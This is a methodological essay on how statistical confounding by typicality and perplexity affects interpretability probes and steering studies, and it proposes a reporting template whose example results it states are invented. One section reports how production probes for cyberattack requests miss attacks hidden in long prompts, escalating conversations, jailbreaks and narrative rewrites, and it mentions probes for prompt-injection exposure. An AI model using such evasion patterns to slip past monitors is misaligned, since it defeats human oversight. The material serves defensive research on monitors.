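In *Principles of confounder selection*, VanderWeele (2019) recommends adjusting for every variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, except those that affect the outcome only through the exposure. In a probing study, the exposure would be the truth label and the outcome the probe's score. If a common cause of the two is unavailable, VanderWeele recommends adjusting for an imperfect measure of it, which usually but not always reduces bias.

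Perplexity could be a collider too, even though it is a property of the text. Suppose a statement's source affects both its label and its perplexity, while its length affects both its perplexity and the probe's score. Without adjustment, a meaningless probe would show no association with truth. Adjusting for perplexity alone creates an association, because statements from different sources with the same perplexity will tend to differ in length. Adjusting for length as well removes it.

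### Perplexity from the model under study

VanderWeele suggests using the order of events to tell confounders from mediators, since an exposure can't affect something that happened before it. Corpus counts pass this test easily because the text existed before the model did. The studied model's perplexity does not, because the model computes it from the same activations that the researcher is trying to explain:

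text → activations → perplexity.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) provides direct evidence for the second arrow. Models received two copies of a sentence, and the researchers disturbed the activations for only one. This changed that copy's likelihood, although its words were the same. In some tests, the disturbed copy was the more likely one.

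Adjusting for the studied model's perplexity can therefore remove a real effect. Suppose an activation's position along a probe's direction correlates with truth at 0.8. The model also uses this direction to predict text, so the position correlates with perplexity at −0.9. If perplexity has no other connection with truth, the two correlate at −0.72. Adjusting for perplexity then lowers the correlation between position and truth from 0.80 to 0.50, even though there was no confounding. The adjustment removes more of the signal when the model is better at using information about truth to predict text.

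In their study of grammar, Prins and colleagues use token-level perplexity to measure what the model is doing, so adjusting for perplexity would remove the outcome.

A sensible check is to run the analysis three times, adjusting for perplexity from the studied model, perplexity from a separate base model, and corpus counts in turn. If a probe's result survives all three adjustments, typicality is unlikely to explain most of it. If the result disappears only after adjusting for the studied model's perplexity, that adjustment may have removed a real effect, or that perplexity may be the best measure of what the model was trained on. Inputs that are true but atypical, or false but typical, are a better way to decide between these explanations, and Li and Kim's design does the same for grammar.

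Adjusting for perplexity from a separate model can also mislead. People tend to repeat true claims more often than false ones, so truth may itself make a statement more common. The adjustment is still right for testing whether a probe detects anything about truth beyond how common a statement is. But it discards information the probe could legitimately use, so it is a bad fit for measuring how well the probe identifies true statements in practice.

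Steering studies face a similar problem with the perplexity of the model's output. Andric compared steered responses that had similar perplexities, to check that the effect of steering wasn't just a change in fluency. The effect barely changed, from 0.545 to 0.571 standard deviations. But steering can change the output's perplexity, so matching on it selects responses by something the intervention may have affected. In an experiment where steering greatly reduced fluency, the matched responses could be an unusual subset. Matching on the prompt's perplexity avoids this because the prompt comes before the intervention.

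### Noise in the typicality score

Even when typicality is a confounder, adjusting for a noisy measure of it removes only part of the confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with a simulation of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49 over 120 days. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduces it only to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repeats of the simulation, ice cream sales still appeared linked to deaths after adjustment for the ratings.

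A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects what it is supposed to measure. The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, which is common for a single survey question.

The same calculation works for typicality. Suppose a probe's score and the truth label each correlate at 0.6 with true typicality and have no other connection. Their correlation with each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A typicality score with a reliability of 0.7 correlates with true typicality at √0.7, or about 0.84, so it correlates with both the probe's score and the label at about 0.50. The correlation that remains after adjustment is

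(0.36 − 0.50²) / (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.14.

If the measure of typicality were perfect, the association between the probe's output and truth would be zero after adjustment. Because the measure is imperfect, some association remains, and the researcher would probably conclude that the probe detects something about truth beyond typicality, which is false in this example.

Collecting more data makes this error more likely, because the estimate becomes more precise but is still of the wrong quantity. The remaining correlation would be statistically significant at the 5% level about 30% of the time with 100 statements and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

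Nobody seems to have measured how reliably perplexity measures typicality. If perplexity and corpus counts were equally reliable measures of the same thing, with unrelated errors, the size of their correlation would equal their reliability. Haller and colleagues report a correlation of −0.69 between dataset averages, which under these assumptions would imply a reliability of about 0.7. The reliability for individual short statements is probably lower. If it were 0.4, the remaining correlation in the example would be 0.25.

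One remedy is to combine several measures. Averaging two standardized scores with reliabilities of 0.7 and unrelated errors would raise the reliability to about 0.82 and reduce the remaining correlation to 0.09. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend a structural equation model, which treats the true variable as unobserved and the scores as noisy readings of it. If only one score is available, the researcher can assume a reliability, correct for the measurement error it implies, and repeat the analysis with other plausible values. A finding isn't convincing if it holds only when perplexity is assumed to have a reliability above 0.95.

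The correction requires more data when the measure is less reliable. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations with strong confounding, detecting a true remaining correlation of 0.2 took about 200 observations with a perfect measure, 400 with a reliability of 0.8 and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.4.

### Missing comparisons, floors and ceilings

Adjusting for typicality requires groups that overlap in typicality. If all the true statements in a dataset have perplexities below 20 and all the false ones are above 30, there are no true and false statements of similar perplexity to compare. The problem is obvious with matching, which produces no pairs, and with stratification, where each stratum contains only true or only false statements. A regression will still produce an estimate by extrapolating into regions without data. Plotting the typicality of true and false statements before fitting anything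 is an easy way to spot the lack of overlap.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests whether Pythia-160M's output vectors for tokens encode categories of meaning. It compares each category with random sets of tokens that have similar frequency, length, capitalization and other properties. When no token fits all the criteria, the procedure relaxes them, so even this careful matching leaves some comparisons less closely matched than others. Researchers who relax their criteria should report how often they did so. They can instead limit the claim to the range where both groups exist, or write new inputs where one group is missing.

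The properties this study matches include the length of each token's vector, which is part of the model. If a category's meaning affects that length, matching on it could remove some of the signal, just as adjusting for the model's own perplexity could.

Floors and ceilings can distort comparisons of probes as well as comparisons of steering effects. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes simulations in which a ceiling or floor shrank a real difference between two groups towards zero and narrowed its confidence interval, which biased statistical tests towards finding the groups equivalent. A researcher could therefore become confident that two probes perform equally well on typical text when the test is too easy to show a difference.

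A ceiling can also reverse the apparent direction of an interaction. Suppose a new probe and an old one have these accuracies:

| Statements | Old probe | New probe | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical | 90% | 97% | 7 | 1.28 |
| Untypical | 60% | 75% | 15 | 0.69 |

The new probe helps more on untypical text if the gain is measured in percentage points, but more on typical text if it is measured in log odds. Uri Simonsohn pointed out in a 2017 post on the research-methods blog Data Colada that the sign of the interaction coefficient in a logistic regression need not match the sign of the effect on the outcome. Percentage points are usually the right choice for someone deciding where to use the probe, since they translate directly into the number of errors. Researchers who report the accuracies themselves let readers calculate either measure.

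*Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes models for continuous scores that pile up at a limit. These models treat a maximum score as meaning "at least this high". Writing harder test items is a better solution when possible.

### Datasets and individual inputs

A regression can use the average typicality of each dataset or the typicality of each input, and the two can give different results. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% on three datasets with average perplexities of 10, 30 and 90. Across the dataset averages, accuracy falls 10 points each time perplexity triples. Yet within each dataset, the probe might be equally accurate on the most and least predictable statements. The drop could then be due to differences in subject or difficulty between the datasets, and not to perplexity. The dataset-level slopes that Haller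 and colleagues published have this weakness.

A researcher can estimate both relationships at once. For statement i in dataset j, with log-perplexity tᵢⱼ and dataset average t̄ⱼ, the equation is

mᵢⱼ = β₀ + β_W(tᵢⱼ − t̄ⱼ) + β_B t̄ⱼ + uⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here β_W is the effect within datasets, β_B is the effect between them, and uⱼ accounts for other reasons a dataset may be harder or easier. The outcome m has to be defined for each statement, so AUC won't work, because it is computed over a set of statements. A good choice is the distance of the probe's score from its decision boundary, with a negative sign when the probe is wrong.

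Estimating β_B reliably requires many datasets, no matter how many statements each one contains. β_W is usually more informative about typicality because statements in the same dataset tend to share a format and subject.

Li and Kim used a related statistical model for pairs of datasets. They trained a grammar probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40, then asked whether accuracy depended on how similar the two datasets were in sentence length, vocabulary and the language model's representations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the datasets were more similar, but the probes were still well above chance after adjustment for similarity. This result is more convincing because the similarity of representations comes from the language model's own activations, so adjusting for it may also have removed some of the grammar signal.

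### Samples large enough for interactions

Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) why detecting a difference in effects between groups takes much more data than detecting an average effect. Suppose a researcher has N inputs, half typical and half untypical, and applies a treatment such as steering to half of each group. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N for the average effect and 4σ/√N for the difference between the two groups' effects.

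The difference in effect between typical and atypical inputs is often smaller than the average effect. If steering has an effect of 25 on typical inputs and 15 on atypical ones, the average is 20 and the difference is 10. The difference is half as large as the average and its standard error is twice as large, so the researcher needs 4² = 16 times as many inputs to detect it with the same statistical power. If 500 questions are enough to detect the average effect, detecting the difference takes 8,000. With effects of 30 and 10, the factor falls to 4, and with effects of 40 and 0, the researcher needs no extra inputs.

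A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. If it does find a significant difference, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average.

Another post on Data Colada warns against concluding that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in only one of them. Suppose steering has an effect of 0.5 on typical inputs and 0.3 on untypical ones, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the effect on typical inputs is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the two effects is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, which could easily be due to chance. The post also describes researchers who split their data in different ways until one split gives a significant interaction. Choosing the typicality measure and the cutoffs between bands in advance prevents this.

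Interpretability researchers can often use the larger samples because generating and running another thousand prompts takes little time or compute. Testing several versions of each input helps even more. If the outcomes for the typical and untypical versions of a question correlate at 0.8, comparing those versions takes a fifth as many questions as comparing unrelated ones. However, 8,000 statements from four templates contain much less information than 8,000 independent statements, because statements from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

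### A mixed-effects model of logical reasoning

In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) asked ten open models whether a conclusion followed from two premises. For example, if Jane is watching a show or John is reading a book, and Jane isn't watching a show, is John reading a book? They combined each of 24 logical forms with the same 1,000 pairs of everyday activities, so differences between forms couldn't come from the subject matter.

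Their outcome was soft accuracy, the probability of the correct answer as a share of the total probability of "Yes" and "No". For questions where the answer was "Yes", they fitted the model

soft accuracy ~ modality + argument form + perplexity + (1 + perplexity | model).

Modality is whether the statements use "must", "may" or neither. The term in brackets makes this a mixed-effects model. It gives each language model its own average accuracy and slope for perplexity, so one unusual model can't determine the overall result. Modality, argument form and perplexity together explained 34% of the variance in soft accuracy, and including differences between language models raised this to 54%.

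Higher perplexity went with lower accuracy in every model, but the overall correlation was only −0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance. Logical form mattered far more. Across all questions, Llama 3 70B averaged a soft accuracy of 0.84 with "may" and 0.55 with "must".

The correlation is weak partly because the perplexities span a narrow range. Under Mistral 7B, the questions had an average perplexity of 9.8 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Wang and Shi therefore wrote a second set of questions with the same logical forms but nonsense words, such as "Neva is balaring a montery". This raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30, but for a good number of the logical forms, average accuracy did not fall.

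Nonsense words avoid the legibility problem that typos cause. The answer depends only on the logical form, so replacing the activities with nonsense words makes the text less typical without removing any information needed to answer. The same approach would work for probes of properties that don't depend on the meaning of particular words, such as whether a sentence is a question.

Wang and Shi also list four reasons why text can be improbable, which are that it is out of context, ungrammatical, grammatical but odd in meaning, or sensible but rare. A single coefficient for perplexity does not distinguish between these. Nonsense words mainly test oddness of meaning, so the result may not carry over to rare facts or broken grammar.

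Their model would need some changes for interpretability research. It has no interaction between perplexity and logical form, so it adjusts for perplexity without testing whether the differences between forms depend on perplexity. It also treats questions about the same activities as unrelated, which may make the estimates look more precise than they are. For a truth probe, a researcher could use the probe's score as the outcome and include as predictors the statement's truth, its log-perplexity under a separate base model, and the interaction between the two. A separate intercept for each fact would account for several versions of the same statement, and a term for the type of change would distinguish typos from rare words.

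## Arguments for and against reporting results by typicality

Analysing results by typicality requires extra inputs, more computation and several judgement calls. The main reason to do it anyway is that every interpretability result comes from a particular set of inputs, and a different mix could give a different result. If researchers don't state which inputs a claim covers, readers may assume it covers all of them.

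Other fields already ask authors to state such limits. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, a 2017 paper, proposes that psychologists state in every research article which people, situations and stimuli they expect their findings to extend to. The OECD (2023) includes "a defined domain of applicability" in its checklist for models that predict a chemical's effects from its structure.

### What interpretability proposals ask authors to state

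Joshi and colleagues come closest to asking researchers to report typicality. Their checklist has a line that begins "This applies to: (and not beyond)". The sample answer limits a finding to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks. They also ask what was varied, such as prompt templates or random seeds, and warn against claiming generality from a single distribution. A researcher could complete the checklist without saying how typical the prompts were, but that information would fit easily under "applies to".

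Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask authors to number the assumptions behind a causal claim and say what evidence would count against each one. For circuits, these include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway that matters. None of the assumptions they list concerns the choice of prompts. But transfer tests show that a circuit can be complete on one template and incomplete on another, so the completeness assumption is vague until the author names the inputs. Lin and Liu also report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions, but their coders read only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. A smaller audit that searched the main text of ten papers also found none.

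Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, ask researchers to consider how much an interpretation depends on the measurement method and which parts of a mechanism stay the same across conditions. One of their examples involves the input distribution, though they don't single it out. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies across inputs.

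In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) focuses on generalizing from one model to another. He proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond, such as having the same function, occurring in similar layers or appearing at the same point in training. He mentions prompts only in a footnote, as a possible further source of variation.

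Trott's own experiment includes a check on inputs. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged at about the same time, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied. They behaved very similarly across the ten English stories used as inputs. However, all ten are naturalistic prose, so they probably cover a narrow range of typicality.

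### Unusual inputs in safety work

Safety researchers have a stronger reason to care about unusual inputs, because people trying to misuse a model can phrase their requests however they like. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks missed by a simple linear probe and by the more elaborate probe they selected for further experiments.

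| Attack prompts | Missed by the linear probe | Missed by the selected probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short requests | 14% | 9% |
| Requests placed in very long prompts | 99% | 3% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 63% | 26% |
| Requests altered with known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% |
| Requests rewritten as narratives | 48% | 42% |

A developer who had tested the linear probe only on short requests would not have known that it missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. This is strong evidence that researchers should state which inputs they tested, but much weaker evidence that they should describe those inputs by typicality.

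The long prompts are mostly GitHub code, which is common in pretraining data. The linear probe fails on them because it averages its score over all tokens, so a short attack hardly affects the result. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so adding a 100-token attack to 900,000 tokens of code would barely change it.

The selected probe did worst on the narratives, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and which are presumably fluent. Kramár and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but this probe doesn't seem to fail most often on the least typical text.

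### Constructed prompts and natural text

Researchers who use templates can object that artificial prompts let them isolate the cause of a difference in the model's activations. If two prompts differ only in one name, any difference in activations must come from that name. Two passages of ordinary prose differ in many ways, so the cause is harder to identify.

Neuroscientists have argued about the same trade-off for decades. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defended artificial stimuli in research on the primary visual cortex. Since the 1980s, researchers had added five elements to the standard model of its neurons, all discovered with simple stimuli such as bars and striped patterns. Many features occur together in photographs, so it is hard to tell which one a neuron is responding to. Rust and Movshon therefore recommended building models with artificial stimuli and testing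 them with natural ones.

They also wrote that nobody had shown that any response to natural images contradicted the extended model. This gives the model only limited support because, as they acknowledged, nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell.

In *A natural approach to studying vision*, published in the same issue, Felsen and Dan (2005) argued that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how the brain processes what it encounters in nature. Most ideas about sensory processing had come from experiments with simple stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that these were enough.

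Later results support both sides. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026), white noise revealed the spatial scale at which retinal cells combine signals, but a naturalistic movie did not, probably because it contained too little fine detail. But *Encoding of naturalistic optic flow by motion sensitive neurons of nucleus rotundus* (2013) reports that zebra finch neurons' responses to artificial motion did not predict their responses to naturalistic motion.

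Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, suggests that the best choice of stimulus depends on how selective the cells are. Random noise works well for cells in the retina and primary visual cortex that respond to a broad range of patterns. Cells in later visual areas can be so selective that random noise almost never contains anything they respond to, so researchers can find effective stimuli faster with natural images.

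This debate gives interpretability researchers a good reason to keep using templates, but not to leave typicality unmeasured. Computing a prompt's perplexity leaves the experiment just as controlled. Researchers can even use a template to isolate typicality, for example by comparing common names with rare ones. Even Rust and Movshon, the strongest advocates of artificial stimuli here, treat natural stimuli as the final test.

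The case for templates is also weaker in one respect than the case for striped patterns. Victor explains that if a neuron is approximately linear, its responses to a set of simple patterns predict its response to any image made from them. Nobody has shown that a language model's response to prose can be predicted from its responses to template sentences. Testing on natural text is therefore more important for language models, and it also takes far fewer resources than recording from neurons.

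### The choice of reference distribution

Pretraining text may be the wrong reference for measuring typicality, because a company that runs a monitor mainly wants to know how well the monitor works on its users' messages. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested their probes on real traffic with personal information removed, and took the training and test traffic from different Google products. When they chose decision thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

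Deployment data is clearly the better choice for evaluating a deployed monitor. But it can't show whether a probe fails on some text because the model saw little text like it in pretraining. User traffic is also private and changes over time, so outside researchers can't repeat the test. A study of a deployed monitor should report results on deployment data first and add typicality in pretraining if it helps explain the failures.

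Models also learn from instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so web text may be only part of what shaped them. A request in a chat template may look rare in the pretraining data even though the template appeared throughout the model's later training. Reinforcement learning is harder to account for, because the model learns from its own attempts and there is no fixed corpus to search.

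This objection is most convincing for claims about refusals, an assistant's personality or long chains of reasoning, which depend heavily on later training. It is less convincing for claims about facts and grammar. On the True-False dataset, Haller and colleagues found nearly the same slope for the non-linear probe in the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, so later training seems to have made little difference to the probe. The slope for the model's own answers changed more. But this is only one pair of models, and many newer models have had much more reinforcement learning.

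The practical solution is to name the training stage as well as the corpus. Some open releases, such as OLMo 3, include the post-training data, so researchers can measure typicality separately for each stage. Synthetic text that developers use in pretraining is part of the pretraining distribution, but counts from a public web archive will miss it.

Most pretraining corpora are closed, which makes it harder to report results by typicality. Trott considers a similar objection, that most developers don't release random seeds or training checkpoints, and replies that a question can be important even if it is hard to study, and that researchers can use open models such as Pythia and OLMo 2. The same reply works here. Typicality is also easier to study in one respect, because computing perplexity doesn't require the corpus.

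### Different changes with the same score

A typicality score puts typos, rare names, translations and odd formats on a single scale, although a model may handle them very differently. Translation into French made Haller and colleagues' truth probes less accurate without raising perplexity. A change of language did much less harm in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), whose probes detect whether an AI agent has read malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Probes trained in one language transferred strongly to another.

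A band of "untypical" inputs could include some that are changed in ways that ruin a probe and others whose changes make no difference, so the band's average would depend on how many of each the researcher happened to include. Changing the measure of typicality could also move inputs into different bands, since perplexity, corpus counts and embedding distance don't always agree.

This is a serious problem, and a better typicality score wouldn't solve it. Researchers should report the kind of change alongside the score and, if possible, test each kind at several levels of typicality. If accuracy depends on whether a statement contains typos or rare words but not on its perplexity, then the kind of change is the useful covariate, and researchers can leave out perplexity.

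### More analysis choices

Reporting by typicality gives researchers more ways to find a result they like. With three measures, two scoring models and three sets of cutoffs, a researcher can run 18 different analyses. If typicality had no effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 60%. The real chance would be lower because the analyses overlap, but still well above 5%.

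Reasonable choices about what to count can change a headline figure. Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% of 185 claims in interpretability papers used language that could suggest more than the method had shown. When they reclassified 12 claims that rested only on conventional wording, the figure fell to 47.0%. Lin and Liu found a similar problem in 19 of 30 papers under a strict rule and in 26 under a permissive one. Both groups rightly published both figures.

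Besides fixing the typicality analysis in advance, researchers can publish the score and outcome for every input so that others can try different bands. Researchers who leave typicality out still choose which templates to test, and readers rarely learn which ones they tried and dropped.

Lin and Liu also consider the worry that required disclosures will become boilerplate. They suggest that reviewers distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. That should be easier with typicality, because a table of results by typicality band is harder to fill with vague phrases than a paragraph about limitations.

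### Alternatives to typicality bands

Researchers have other ways to show how far a result extends.

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several named datasets | Other researchers can easily repeat the test | The datasets differ in many ways at once |
| Specific shifts | The result shows which change causes a failure | Researchers test only the changes they think of |
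| A sample of web text beside the constructed prompts | The result covers ordinary text and shows how unusual the prompts are | The sample has few rare inputs and usually no labels |
| Typicality bands | The result shows what happens as text becomes less familiar | A band can mix different kinds of change |

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports results by named dataset. A standard probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an AUC of 0.63 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A probe that describes activations relative to fixed anchor examples reached 0.75. These results help a developer choose between the two probes, but they don't show whether difficulty, length or notation caused the poor transfer.

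*Legible Failures* (2026) trains a probe once and then tests it separately with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new amount of interference. The probe beat the model's own confidence for all six models under each change, by an average of 0.10 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). Some useful tests vary something other than the text. For example, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) varies the token position at which the probe reads the activations, which no measure of typicality could capture.

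A sample of web text is a good check on claims about ordinary language. But if some kind of input makes up 0.5% of the web, a sample of 1,000 passages will contain only about five examples.

For a deployed monitor, specific shifts should come first, because developers can often list the changes that worry them. For a general claim about what a model represents, it makes more sense to start with constructed prompts and a sample of web text, then add typicality bands if the claim is meant to cover unusual text too.

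### A reporting template

The template below is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard. The study and all of its results are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | A linear probe on OLMo 7B Instruct separates true from false statements about which country a city is in |
| Reference corpus | Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus; post-training data not considered |
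| Measure and scoring model | Perplexity of the bare statement under OLMo 7B Base, with 6-gram counts in Dolma as a check |
| Comparison sample | 1,000 sentences from Dolma, each 8 to 15 tokens long |
| Distribution of the inputs | 1,200 statements: 700 below the sample's median perplexity, 400 from the median to the 90th percentile, and 100 from the 90th to the 99th; half are true in each band |
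| Source of the differences | Unusual phrasing and word order |
| Result by band | AUC of 0.96 (95% interval 0.95 to 0.97), 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) and 0.78 (0.69 to 0.87) |
| Choices made in advance | Measure, scoring model, cutoffs and probe layer |
| Not tested | Perplexity above the 99th percentile, typos, other languages, chat format, or statements longer than 15 tokens |

The 6-gram counts are there because the base and instruction-tuned models are closely related, so adjusting for the base model's perplexity might remove some of the signal the probe detects.

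The AUC falls by 0.18 from the first band to the third, with a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.27. The probe clearly does worse on the least typical statements, but 100 statements are too few to show whether the loss is moderate or large. The entry on the source of the differences also gives readers reason not to expect an AUC of 0.78 on misspelled statements with similar perplexities.

A researcher who has tested only ordinary statements can still use the template, with one band and a longer list of what was not tested. The only extra work is computing the perplexities of the prompts and the comparison sample, which takes a few minutes for a dataset of this size.
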